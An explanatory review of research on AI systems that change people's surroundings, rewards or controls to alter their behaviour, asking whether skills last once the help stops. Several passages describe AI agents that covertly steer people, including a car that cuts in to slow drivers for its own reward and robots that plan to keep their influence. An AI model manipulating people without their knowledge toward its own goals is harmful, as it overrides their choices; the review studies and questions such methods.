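# Does skill transfer when an AI reshapes a person's environment to improve their behaviour?

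## What it means to improve someone by changing their surroundings

An AI system can improve a person's performance without explaining anything to them, for example by moving an object closer, blocking an option, changing the points shown on a screen or correcting the signal from a joystick. The person sometimes doesn't notice why they are doing better. Computer scientists study this help under names such as "environment design" and "influence", and tend to ask whether it works while it lasts. Psychologists who study practice ask what a person can still do once the help stops. Both fields are relevant to whether skill transfers out of a rearranged environment.

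*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) describes a person and a robot cooking together. The person starts chopping tomatoes for a salad because the tomatoes are close by. Dinner would go faster if the robot, which is worse at plating, made the salad and the person plated the main course. Instead of saying so, the robot puts a plate right next to the person to make plating more inviting, or stands between the person and the tomatoes. If this works and the person plates the food, what will they do tomorrow, when the robot is not there?

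At least three answers fit the story. The person may follow a simple rule of taking up whatever is nearest. In that case, the plate worked because of the rule but didn't change it, and when the tomatoes are nearest again tomorrow, the person will chop them. The person may instead have picked up a habit of plating first. Or they may have worked out that plating was the better job because their partner was bad at it, and tomorrow they will look for what the new partner is bad at. Only that last lesson would help them in a kitchen where the new partner plates well but cannot chop.

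### Ways of altering a situation

Changing someone's surroundings means altering the situation they face instead of instructing them. A robot that tells a cook "you plate, I'll do the salad" gives the cook a rule to use later. If it only puts a plate on the counter, an observant cook may still infer the rule. Changing the surroundings also differs from taking over, because the cook has nothing to practise if the robot plates the food itself, and from ordering or simply paying someone. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) defines environment design as limited changes that encourage a behaviour "without directly mandating" it, and does not restrict those changes to money. Some cases are hard to classify. A coupon that pops up at the moment of choice both pays the person and changes the screen, and a steering aid that corrects nearly every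 error comes close to driving the car.

In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh systematically lists such changes. Kirsh was writing about animals and people who rearrange their own surroundings, but the scheme also applies to a helper who does it for someone else. It treats a task as a network of points and arrows. Each point is a situation that requires a choice, each arrow is an action that leads to another point, and certain points count as success. Changing the surroundings can add or remove choice points, change which actions are available, or change where an action leads. It can also leave the network as it is but make a way through easier to find, so that the task takes less thought.

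Moving objects is often the mildest of these changes. The cook could already fetch a plate, and moving it closer cuts the trip from several steps to one. The robot goes further when it stands in front of the tomatoes, because this removes one of the cook's actions for as long as it stays there.

A helper can also add or remove whole options. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova and Dementiev, 2024) studies this mathematically for a person with present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards. The helper adds tasks to a project or deletes them so that the person does the ones the helper considers important. But if the helper deletes the easy route, the person may give up altogether. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), the person quits when the cost they perceive exceeds β times the final reward,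 where β is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures the weight they give the future relative to the present. With a reward of 10 and a β of one half, an immediate cost of 6 is enough to make them quit, because they value the reward at only 5.

A helper can also change the rewards a person sees. In the model in Yu and Ho's *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (2022), the helper raises or lowers the reward for a given action, within a fixed budget, and the person sees only the altered figure. A practical version is a to-do list that awards points. *Digital Companions for Goal-Setting, Goal-Achievement, and Self-Improvement*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes matching each task's immediate reward to its long-term value, so that the task that feels best now is also the best one in the long run. *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement*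 (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments in which this approach helped people to decide better and faster and to procrastinate less. The word "prosthesis" suggests an aid that the person keeps using.

Difficulty works differently, because the helper chooses which cases the person meets. Kirsh's examples are a beaver that passes over a stream too hard to dam, and chess beginners who play other beginners and so never face the positions that experts produce. Avoiding hard cases raises average performance without changing ability. Kirsh considers the strategy worthwhile provided it has no serious later effects "such as preventing learning", and the analysis assumes a creature that has finished learning, so it does not apply to a person still acquiring a skill.

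Finally, a helper can change the effect of the person's controls. For example, when someone flying a drone pushes the stick too far left, the software can correct the signal so that the drone flies straight. In Kirsh's terms, the same action now leads to a different result. This matters for learning because the person sees a good result follow from a poor movement.

### State, action, reward and policy

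Most technical work uses four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. A state is the part of the situation that matters to the task at a given moment, such as where the plates and tomatoes are and what each cook is holding. An action is something one can do in that state. A reward is a number that scores the action or its result. A policy is the rule, explicit or not, that a person or system uses to choose an action in each state, such as "pick up whatever is nearest" or "do the tasks your partner does badly".

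In these terms, the robot changed the state by moving the plate, and the person's action changed too. The question about tomorrow is whether their policy also changed. We can't tell from a single evening, because an old policy can produce a new action in a new state.

Zhang and colleagues model a person's decision as *f*(θ, *e*), where *e* is the surroundings, θ is the person's preferences and abilities, and *f* is their way of turning the two into a choice. The helper changes *e* to *e*′, and the decision becomes *f*(θ, *e*′). The helper may not know θ and may have to estimate it from what the person does, but the model holds both θ and *f* fixed, so when the helper restores *e*, the decision returns to *f*(θ, *e*). The model therefore excludes learning, which would be a change in θ or *f* that outlasts the change in *e*. That is a reasonable simplification for a website that will keep its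 new layout, which is one of the paper's examples, but not for a helper who will eventually leave, because then we want to know whether the person has learned anything.

Hong and colleagues do allow for the person's strategy to change. They suggest that someone who is repeatedly blocked from reaching an ingredient may keep avoiding it after the way is clear. But their tests used a simplified cooking game, and they measured every score with the AI partner still in the kitchen.

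### Better by whose measure

Improving behaviour requires an objective to measure it against. Behaviour is suboptimal if it scores lower on that objective than another available course of action, so the word has no meaning until somebody states the objective and says whose it is. In the cooking game, for example, Hong and colleagues doubled the reward for soups made only of tomatoes for some tests. People playing for the ordinary score, which values all soups equally, then counted as behaving "very suboptimally", even though they had done nothing wrong by the rules they were playing to.

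Sometimes the helper and the person want different things. Yu and Ho give each party a separate reward function, and the helper aims to maximise its own. One of their examples is a website that hands out badges so that users will rate more content. Another is an assistant that reminds people who want to spend less time on social networks to do so. The change to the environment may be much the same in both cases, so researchers who report "better decisions" have to say whether they mean better by the helper's goals or by the person's own.

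Even a shared objective covers only part of what matters to a person. Kirsh points out that leaving a good nutcracking stone near the nuts helps with nutcracking but may also alert predators. In the kitchen, the shared aim was to get dinner on the table quickly. If the person had wanted to practise their knife work, chopping the tomatoes would have been the right choice and the plate would have been a nuisance.

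### Performance and learning

Once the objective is settled, a score shows how well someone is doing on it now. Psychologists have long distinguished this performance from learning, and either can change without the other. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of experiments on movement and memory, defines learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support later use, and performance as the temporary fluctuations observed during practice or just after it.

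A 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik showed that rats can learn with little outward sign. Three groups of rats were put in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found none until day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once the food appeared, its errors immediately dropped to about the level of the group that always found food, which suggests that it had been learning the maze all along.

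People can perform better during practice yet learn less, so immediate results can mislead anyone who judges help by them. In 1979, Shea and Morgan had people learn three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over small wooden barriers in a set order. Everyone practised each movement 18 times. One group finished all its trials of one movement before starting the next, while the other practised the three in random order. The first group was faster throughout practice, but the random-order group did better overall when tested 10 minutes and 10 days later.

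Asking the learners would not have helped much. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a survey in which 93 per cent of students judged cramming more effective than spacing out their study, although a century of results shows the opposite.

These experiments varied the order and timing of practice, and none involved an AI that rearranged anything, so they bear on the cooking robot only by analogy. They do show that a score taken during practice can overstate or understate learning, and there is no obvious reason why a score taken beside a helpful robot should be more reliable. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction between performance and learning to today's AI tools. The corresponding terms in education are effects "with" a technology, which last while one uses it, and effects "of" it, which remain afterwards.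 Perkins (1993) credits these terms to a 1991 paper written with Salomon and Globerson.

### Testing what remains

Assisted performance is how well a person does with help, and unaided performance is how well the same person does without it. Two kinds of unaided test can show whether the person has learned. A retention test repeats the practised task after a delay, often of about 24 hours. The delay gives the temporary effects of practice time to fade, and a night's sleep helps fix a new movement in memory. A transfer test changes the task or the setting. Anderson and Bischof (2013) used both tests in *Learning and Performance with Gesture Guides*. They had 36 people practise four pen gestures, 60 times each, with one of four kinds of on-screen guide. To test retention, they had people draw the gestures from memory, with no guide or feedback, after 15 minutes and again about a day later.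 People then drew the gestures with the left hand to test transfer.

In a retention test, the cook would work in the same kitchen the next day with a partner who is equally bad at plating and doesn't move anything. This would show whether the cook had only been picking up whatever was nearest. It would not distinguish a habit of plating first from an understanding of why to do so, because either would lead the cook to plate first. A transfer test would distinguish them by pairing the cook with the partner who plates well and chops badly.

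Suppose a restaurant runs the retention test on three groups of cooks and counts how many of every 100 orders go out on time. These figures are invented.

| Outcome | Before, without help | During, robot rearranges the kitchen | A day later, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| No change | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Loss | 40 | 70 | 30 |

The middle column is the same in every row. The cook and the arrangement produce a score of 70 together, so we can't tell from it how much would remain without the arrangement. Hong and colleagues write that agents like theirs can "serve implicitly as coaches". That is a claim about the last column, but their experiments measure only the middle one.

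The last column is still not enough, because people also improve through ordinary practice. Suppose a fourth group cooks for the same number of evenings in a kitchen nobody rearranges, and goes from 40 to 55. Compared with that group, the lasting gain of 20 shrinks to 5, since practice alone would have produced the other 15. The row marked "no change" now looks like a loss of 15, because those cooks spent their evenings with the robot and missed what practice would have taught them. If the fourth group had instead fallen from 40 to 35, perhaps because the menu got harder, the same row would count as a small success. Dependence covers both people who fall below where they started and people who fall below the level they would have reached without help, and only a comparison group can reveal the second kind.

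Studies of AI in education have begun to make this comparison, though they concern help that students can see and often ask for. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes a study of school mathematics in which pupils who practised with a general-purpose AI tool did better during practice than pupils who practised without it, but worse on a later unaided exam. The same review reports that undergraduates with an AI physics tutor built for particular lessons scored higher on an immediate test than peers in an active-learning class. The effect can therefore be positive or negative, though the physics test came too soon to show whether the gain lasts.

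Other studies support narrower conclusions. Anderson and Bischof had no group that practised without a guide, so they could rank the four guides but could not tell whether any was better than unguided practice. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks and randomly assigned them to different kinds of further study. But every participant had first taken the AI-assisted pretest, so the experiment compares the kinds of further study and cannot isolate the effect of the pretest.

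When researchers cannot assign people at random, they can look for a comparison within existing records. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with problems that are hard for AI. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer in supervised tests without AI fell by 25 per cent for the AI-solvable problems relative to the others, with a margin of error from 2 to 44 per cent. Anything else that made the AI-solvable problems harder for students over those years would produce the same pattern.

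## How AI systems alter a situation to correct behaviour

The idea of an AI system that corrects people's behaviour by changing their situation took its present form in two papers, from Yu and Ho in 2022 and Hong and colleagues in 2023. Yu and Ho use a formula for how a person makes decisions to calculate which rewards to change. Hong and colleagues' software learns ways to influence a partner from recordings of people playing a cooking game together. Players did better with the help in both experiments, but neither team tested anyone after withdrawing it. The possible results of such a test also differ between the two models, because only one allows for people changing.

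### Changing rewards on a budget

In Yu and Ho's model, the person does all the acting, and the helper, called the principal, can only change the task, within a budget. Earlier work on "policy teaching" used much the same setup but assumed that the person always picks the best course by their own rewards. Yu and Ho prove that if the principal plans for someone who looks all the way ahead but the person is short-sighted, the principal may collect a vanishingly small fraction of the reward that a correct model would have brought.

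They represent the person as a planner, H, which takes an environment *w* and returns a policy π, so that H(*w*) = π. A discount function, *d*(*t*), represents the person's bias by giving the weight the person now places on a reward *t* steps away. Someone without such a bias uses *d*(*t*) = γᵗ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1. A short-sighted person uses the same weights up to a horizon of τ steps and a weight of zero after that, so a person with τ = 0 considers only the immediate reward. A person with present bias uses *d*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*), where a larger *k* means a stronger bias.

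That last formula explains a common reversal of preference. Most people would rather have 11 dollars in 101 days than 10 dollars in 100 days, yet many would take 10 dollars today over 11 tomorrow. With *k* = 1, 10 dollars today is worth the full 10 and 11 dollars tomorrow is worth 5.50, so the person takes the 10. When both sums are 100 days further away, they are worth about 0.099 and 0.108 dollars, so the person prefers the 11. A constant γ cannot produce this switch, because each day of delay shrinks both sums by the same factor. A present-biased person therefore plans one thing and later does another, and the model represents what they expect to do and what they will do separately.

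The principal has two tools. One is to alter the displayed rewards before the person starts, at a cost equal to the size of each change. The other is to offer an extra reward at the moment of choice, as a shop does with a coupon. Yu and Ho call this an "action nudge", although it is an incentive and most writers on nudges would not count it as one. The smallest incentive that works is

*c* = Q(chosen action) − Q(desired action),

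where Q is the total reward the person perceives in taking an action now and then carrying on as they expect to. The price of changing someone's mind thus depends on how the options look to them, whatever the options are really worth.

Finding the best set of changes within the budget is computationally hard in general, because each change to the rewards can alter the person's whole policy, which the principal must then recompute. When the principal changes rewards, Yu and Ho make the problem easier by modelling the person as more likely, but not certain, to choose actions that look better. Behaviour then changes smoothly with the rewards, so an algorithm can improve the design step by step. For incentives, they reduce the problem to a linear program, which standard software can solve. In simulations, the principal could steer even people whose rewards were the exact opposite of its own,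 though this generally took a larger budget.

### Why a fixed planner cannot learn

Suppose a person comes to a fork where going left earns 3 points now and nothing later, while going right earns 1 point now and 10 at the next step. The person and the helper share the goal of collecting as many points as possible, so going right is better, by 11 points to 3. The person's choice depends on how much weight they give to the next step.

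| Person | Weight on next step | Perceived value of left | Perceived value of right | Choice | Incentive needed on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, γ = 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | Right | None |
| Present bias, *k* = 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 6 | Right | None |
| Present bias, *k* = 10 | 1/11 | 3 | 1.91 | Left | Just over 1.09 |
| Sees only the present, τ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Left | Just over 2 |

The person in the last row compares 3 with 1 and goes left. If the helper adds 2.01 points to the right-hand branch, the person compares 3 with 3.01, goes right, and collects the 10 points at the next step. When the helper withdraws the incentive, the person compares 3 with 1 again and goes left.

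The person would go left even if they had already gone right a thousand times, because H takes only an environment as its input and does not account for earlier visits. Their way of deciding stays fixed, as in the model by Zhang and colleagues.

A real person would probably notice the 10 points. They might remember that this particular fork rewards going right, or they might start looking one step further ahead at every fork, which would raise τ from 0 to 1 in the model. They might also conclude that right is worth taking when a bonus is showing, and go left as soon as it disappears. Only a transfer test at a new fork, with no incentive, would distinguish the person who had started looking ahead from the other two.

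A helper that plans with a fixed H will also keep offering the incentive for as long as its budget lasts, because each visit to the fork brings 8 extra points for an incentive of about 2. Over 50 visits, it uses about 100 points on incentives. If the first incentive was enough to teach the person to look ahead, the other 49 were wasted, but the helper has no reason to stop and find out.

### Three hundred people on a grid

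Yu and Ho recruited 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to test whether real people respond as the model predicts. Each worker played six games on a 10-by-10 grid, moving between squares to collect points that counted towards a cash bonus. The researchers randomly assigned workers to play the unaltered games, to see point values that the algorithm had changed, or to see messages offering a bonus for moving in a certain direction. The workers and the principal had the same objective, the total of the original points.

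Changing the rewards produced an average gain of 142.9 points at a cost of 73.7, and offering incentives produced an average gain of 119.2 points at a cost of 50.3. The net gain was about 69 points either way. The budget was large enough to bring about the best possible decisions if people behaved exactly as the model predicted, so these figures don't show how the methods would compare with a smaller budget.

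The short-sighted model correctly predicted 53.8 per cent of moves in the unaltered games, 54.2 per cent with changed rewards and 68.7 per cent with incentives. A model of a far-sighted player predicted 33.2, 36.9 and 45.9 per cent respectively. Yu and Ho suggest that the incentive messages gave workers extra information, which prompted them to follow the suggested move. If so, the incentives worked partly by telling people where to go, which makes them more like instructions than the formula implies.

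The experiment made workers short-sighted by showing them the points only on squares up to one, two or three steps away, depending on the game. Practice could not have let them see further. A seventh game without help would have been easy to add and could have shown whether workers had picked up a general habit, such as exploring more before settling in one area, but not whether they had overcome a bias of their own, because the experiment imposed that bias. The experiment is direct evidence that altering displayed rewards can raise assisted performance, but it offers no evidence on whether someone who is impatient by temperament becomes less so.

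The model also treats every displayed point alike, whatever its source. *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* (2026) gives reason to doubt this with an experiment in which people designed chairs while receiving a score at each step. The score either tracked the goal of the task or was unrelated to it. Both kinds of score influenced what people did, but the average shift was 19.12 with scores that tracked the goal and 9.64 with unrelated scores. People seem to treat a displayed reward partly as a number to increase and partly as information about what they are trying to do, and the second response is more promising for learning.

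### Effects that wear off by assumption

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) considers tasks that demand effort for a long time with little immediate reward, such as exercises for an injured shoulder. Its model lets an AI system change how a person plans but doesn't account for the person learning. At each step, the AI can raise the person's discount factor γ, make the exercise feel like less of a burden, or do nothing. To raise γ, an app might guide the person through imagining a future event as if it were happening now. To offset the burden, it might award a badge.

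Suppose someone is one exercise session away from a healed shoulder. They value the healed shoulder at 10 and the discomfort of the session at −2. These numbers are invented and leave out the appeal of giving up. With γ at 0.1, the healed shoulder counts as only 1, so they skip the session. If the app raises γ to 0.3, the healed shoulder counts as 3, and they exercise. At the next step γ is back at 0.1, because Nofshin and colleagues assume that each intervention has only a temporary effect. They tested their planning method on simulated people and did not measure how long such effects last.

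Under this assumption, the helper mainly has to decide when to intervene. In one of the paper's examples, the best plan for a very impatient person who finds the exercises a heavy burden is to do nothing until the last step before the goal and then raise γ. For an equally impatient person with a lighter burden, the best plan is to help at each of the first four steps and then leave them to finish alone. They finish because the goal is now close enough that even someone with a γ of 0.1 will pursue it. They haven't learned anything, even though the plan resembles the way a teacher might gradually withdraw support.

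The shoulder stays healed, however. Once the person reaches the goal, they stay there, so the help does lasting good even though they make decisions exactly as they did before, and for many purposes that is enough. If the same person injures a knee a year later, the model predicts that they will need the app again.

Susan Murphy, one of the paper's authors, has since worked on a system that aims for more lasting change. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that will send people suggestions for physical activity twice a day in a forthcoming trial. The software chooses suggestions to improve how people feel about being active, because those feelings help to keep them active over the long term. It also has to account for the risk that frequent suggestions become a burden. If the approach works,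 today's suggestion will change how the person responds next month, whereas Nofshin and colleagues assume that no such change occurs.

### Joining fragments of recorded play

Hong and colleagues use offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns only from a fixed set of recordings. They use no formulas for human bias because, they argue, people have too many biases for anyone to write them all down. They also argue that letting software experiment on people to discover their weaknesses could be unsafe.

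Each step in the recordings contains a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The software uses these steps to estimate Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. It repeatedly moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so value passes backwards from a reward to the states that came before it. Because the steps can come from different recordings, the software can join pieces of different games.

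In one recording from the kitchen game, a player who has picked up a plate by mistake leaves it on the counter and goes to fetch onions. In another, a player notices a plate close by, abandons their plan and plates a soup, which earns points. The software learns from the second recording that any state in which a plate lies near the partner has a high value, and the first recording contains an action that leads to such a state. By combining the two, it learns to put a plate near its partner so that the partner will plate the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found that nobody had made this complete move. Software that only imitated the players would have copied the misplaced plate as an occasional mistake.

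The software may overestimate the value of actions that no player ever tried, because the recordings contain no results to correct the estimate. To reduce this risk, the algorithm lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data.

In Hong and colleagues' example game, the partner is carrying an onion when the AI leaves the plate, then drops the onion and plates the soup. This kind of influence is hard to classify. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* points out that people who cook together without speaking place things within each other's reach when they want something done. A player might therefore read the plate as a request, which would make it close to an instruction.

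### A strategy that can change

The plate affects what the partner does next. In a second set of experiments, Hong and colleagues tried to affect what the partner would do later by adding a latent strategy, *z*, a short list of numbers that represents the partner's current plan. The AI cannot observe this plan directly, so it calculates *z* from the last four states of the game and adjusts the calculation until *z* helps predict the partner's next action. It then chooses its own action based on the state and *z*.

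In this model *z* can change, and its next value depends on its current value, the current state and the AI's action. A partner who starts with an "onion" strategy may therefore end up with a "tomato" strategy and act differently in the same kitchen. At the fork, the equivalent would be an incentive that led someone who goes left to go right, and to keep going right after the incentive was gone. The fixed planner does not model this kind of lasting change.

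In the test case, tomato soups earned double the reward. When the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, the AI stood in the way. Once the partner turned towards the tomatoes, the AI went back to its own work.

However, a new value of *z* does not prove that the partner has a new policy, because the software computes *z* from recent behaviour. A partner who always takes the nearest ingredient within reach will look like a tomato-picker for as long as the onions are out of reach. The same difficulty arises with other models of influence. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared-control robot that plans for the person's learning. It criticises an earlier family of models on the grounds that a person in repeated contact with a robot may be "only reacting".

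A partner who keeps choosing tomatoes just after the AI stops blocking the onions, when the onions are in easy reach, has probably changed their policy, at least for the moment, whereas one who goes back to onions was only avoiding the obstruction. Each game in which the AI stopped blocking therefore included a brief test of whether the partner's policy had changed. Hong and colleagues show one such game in pictures but do not count how often partners returned to the onions.

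### What the players knew and what they did

Ten people tested the AI partners in both sets of experiments. For each method and kitchen layout, Hong and colleagues recorded 30 games of 400 steps, an average of three per person. People scored more alongside the new AI partners than alongside software that imitated recorded players. In the second set of experiments, the version with a latent strategy also beat one that received the same game history but did not have to summarise it as a strategy.

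How we read these scores depends partly on what the players knew about the changed reward. When recording games for the tomato experiments, the researchers told one player in each pair that tomato soups earned double the reward, and told the other only that they were missing some information. In the recordings for the earlier experiments, most pairs played by the ordinary rules, but in five games one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to the counters and the other did not know about it. The paper does not report what the ten people in the final tests knew.

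If the players knew that tomatoes were worth double, they had their own reason to choose them, and the blocking may have served mainly as a reminder. If they didn't know, they were playing sensibly under the ordinary scoring, and a higher score would show that the influence worked but not that their skill had improved.

Hong and colleagues offer two further results as evidence that the players had changed. One is that pairs earned far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. They argue that the tomato-seeking AI changes its behaviour only when its partner does, so the rise must reflect a change in the partner. But each game starts with an empty pot. Someone has to fetch three ingredients, wait for them to cook and find a plate before the pair can earn anything from a soup, so almost any competent pair will earn less at the start. Hong and colleagues report this comparison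 for their own AI partners but not for the imitating software, which would have shown how much of the rise comes from starting with an empty pot.

Familiarity could also play a part, since the same ten people played many games with several partners in the experiments by Hong and colleagues. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, includes a study of people playing a version of the same game with an AI partner. The people's share of the dishes delivered grew over successive games, while the pair's total stayed roughly constant. This shift can't explain a rising total, but it shows that people change how they play as they get used to a partner.

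The other result is more convincing. The researchers paired each AI with a scripted partner that always went for the onions, whatever the AI did. All the methods scored about the same with this partner, so the better scores with real people depended on a partner who could respond, not on the AI being a better cook. The test doesn't show how long the response lasts, because a person who steps round an obstacle and a person who adopts a new strategy are both responding.

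### Steering whole teams

Researchers still usually test such methods in the cooking game. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) train an AI to steer a team towards good teamwork, using no recordings of people. In the first stage, simulated players earn a reward for influence, based on how much an action raises the predicted chance that a teammate will soon make a move that substantially changes the kitchen. A player who raises that chance from 20 to 70 per cent by putting an onion on a shared counter earns 0.5. Influence isn't always helpful, so the researchers also score how well each simulated team does.

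The AI then receives a bonus whenever the current team becomes more like the better teams in the collection. Suppose the collection contains two teams, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the current team looks 20 per cent like the first and 80 per cent like the second. Its estimated quality is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the resemblance is 60 to 40 a few steps later, the estimate rises to 0.66 and the AI receives a bonus proportional to the 0.24 increase. It receives no penalty when the estimate falls.

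Thirty people took part in the human study. Ten played alone with an AI partner, and twenty played in pairs with one. Sheng and Paleja told them the rules and the objective but not how the AI partners worked, and did not let them talk. In a layout that requires a long chain of hand-overs, single players averaged 251.4 with the steering AI, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 with two other AI partners. In a layout where players depend on one another for ingredients, pairs scored 479.1, compared with 435.1 and 423.0. Sheng and Paleja report clear gains in only these two of the six combinations of layout and team size.

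This study is clearer than its predecessor about what participants knew, and they were playing for the stated objective. But its main measure was again the team's score with the AI present. Each person played with all three AI partners in random order, so the researchers could have checked whether people played better with an ordinary partner after playing with the steering one. They did not report this comparison. A final game between two people would have been an even better test.

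Other recent work uses similar tools for different purposes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also describes an AI that infers a partner's strategy in the cooking game, but this AI adapts itself to the person. If the person chops badly, the AI does the chopping, and the team's score can rise without any change in the person. In *Proactive Environment Design to Enhance Reward Alignment and Human Intent Prediction*, Tung has a robot arrange objects and virtual obstacles to change how people move, so that it can predict sooner what they are reaching for.

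Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, comes closer to asking whether the person's ability improves. The thesis develops methods for setting targets that people evaluated by an AI system can reach, so that they improve as much as possible. It distinguishes genuine improvement from gaming, in which people raise their score without getting better at what it is supposed to measure.

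### When people adapt to the influence

The most direct evidence against a fixed planner comes from an experiment in which the planner's influence on people faded. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people shared a simulated road with an autonomous car that tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them. The car chose its moves using a fixed model of how drivers respond. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the car 36 times, on highways, at intersections and at roundabouts.

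The car's tactics worked at first and then lost their effect. By the end, online participants passed the car significantly more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. Participants driving in the simulator also made significantly more progress along the road by the end. They had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so they had probably learned something about this particular car rather than just improved at the simulator.

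If H were fixed, a driver would respond to the same merge the thirty-sixth time just as they did the first. Real drivers did not, so repeated influence can teach people something. These drivers learned to get round the influence, and they had good reason to, because they earned points for making progress while the car earned its reward by slowing them down. A cook who benefits from a well-placed plate has less reason to resist. The experiment therefore shows only that we can't assume people's responses will stay the same, not that helpful influence fades.

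Sagheb and colleagues consider the latent strategy model used in the cooking game too rigid. In that model, a partner's strategy changes according to a fixed rule, so blocking the onions should have the same effect the fiftieth time as the first. They add a variable for how the person's way of adapting changes. For example, a driver may yield today but become less willing to yield each time the car cuts in. A robot that plans with both variables can hold back now to keep its influence later. In a study with 11 people and a drone, and another with 20 people in a driving simulator, robots using this approach kept their influence over more than 25 interactions better than earlier methods did.

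These robots account for a person's learning when they plan, so that they can keep influencing that person. They maximise their own total reward over the interaction, and that reward has no term for what the person can do after the robots have gone.

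## Guidance: when help during practice weakens later performance

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists who study movement have tested what people can do once help stops, though mostly on tasks much simpler than cooking or driving. In a typical experiment, a student tries to slide a handle along a track in exactly one second, and the experimenter then tells them how long they took. Researchers call this information "knowledge of results". It is a mild form of guidance, meaning any feedback or correction that steers a learner towards the right action during practice. A robot arm that pulls the learner's hand back onto a line is a stronger form.

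In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed the experiments on feedback and found that people who received it less often tended to retain a movement better. Their guidance hypothesis is that feedback helps learners by steering them towards the right movement but harms learning if they come to rely on it. The finding conflicted with the view, common for much of the twentieth century, that more feedback is better. *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Acquisition of Skills in Rats* describes this older view, the Law of Effect, in which feedback about success strengthens the link between a situation and a response and feedback about failure weakens it. An attempt without feedback would then teach nothing.

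Someone who moves a handle feels and hears the movement, and could learn to judge from this whether it was too fast or too slow. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army by Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), suggests that learners who are always told a few seconds later may come to rely on this feedback and never develop the ability to judge for themselves. They don't need this ability during practice, but when the feedback stops, they drift off target without noticing.

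Frequent feedback may also prompt unnecessary corrections. Suppose a student's times average exactly the one-second target but vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If they hear that they were 30 milliseconds slow and speed up by 30 on the next attempt, they are correcting for random variation. If they do this after every attempt, each time reflects the random variation from two attempts, and the standard deviation rises to about 28 milliseconds (20 × √2).

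The hypothesis therefore predicts that people given frequent feedback will perform better during practice than people given less frequent feedback, but worse on a later test without feedback. Researchers call this the reversal effect.

### Feedback after an attempt

In experiments Lavery published in 1962, one group heard its score after each attempt, another saw its scores only after a whole set of attempts, and a third got both. The group that saw only summaries did worst in practice but kept its performance in tests without feedback on later days, while the other two lost much of theirs. The group that got both had all the information the summary group had, so it should have learned at least as much if feedback only supplied useful information.

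Schmidt and Shapiro repeated the idea with 72 students, who practised a back-and-forth movement 140 times with a goal of one second. The experimenter plotted each time on a graph and showed the graph to the student after every attempt, or after every 5, 10 or 15. Average bias during practice, meaning how far a student's typical time lay from the goal, rose steadily with the wait, from 22.3 milliseconds for students who saw the graph every time to 52.1 for those who waited for 15 attempts. Two days later, without the graph, the order had reversed. Bias was about 26 milliseconds in the group that had waited longest and about 51 in the group that had seen every result at once. (One sentence in the 1988 text attaches these two figures to the groups the wrong way round, but the discussion makes the direction clear.)

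This is the predicted pattern, but some details fit the explanation poorly. The groups did not differ reliably ten minutes after practice, even though students who had never learned to detect their own errors should have struggled then too. Schmidt and Shapiro considered whether waiting for feedback had made the students forget less rather than learn more. The students who saw every result did vary slightly more during practice, at 30.8 milliseconds against 26.0 in the group that waited longest, but chance could easily produce a gap that size.

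Their other test of the hypothesis gave weaker evidence. Forty-eight students practised a similar movement, and two days later those who had heard their time after every third attempt had no statistically significant advantage over those who had heard it after every attempt. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that reduced feedback improved retention.

The best-known support for the hypothesis came from Winstein and Schmidt in 1990. People learned to move a lever in a set pattern, and one group received feedback on half of its attempts, often at first and more rarely later. In *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list the study with 58 participants and an effect of 0.67 standard deviations in favour of reduced feedback, so a typical person in the reduced-feedback group did better than about three-quarters of the people who had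 feedback on every attempt. But Marschall and colleagues also note that an earlier experiment in the 1990 paper found no harm from full feedback.

### What the combined evidence shows

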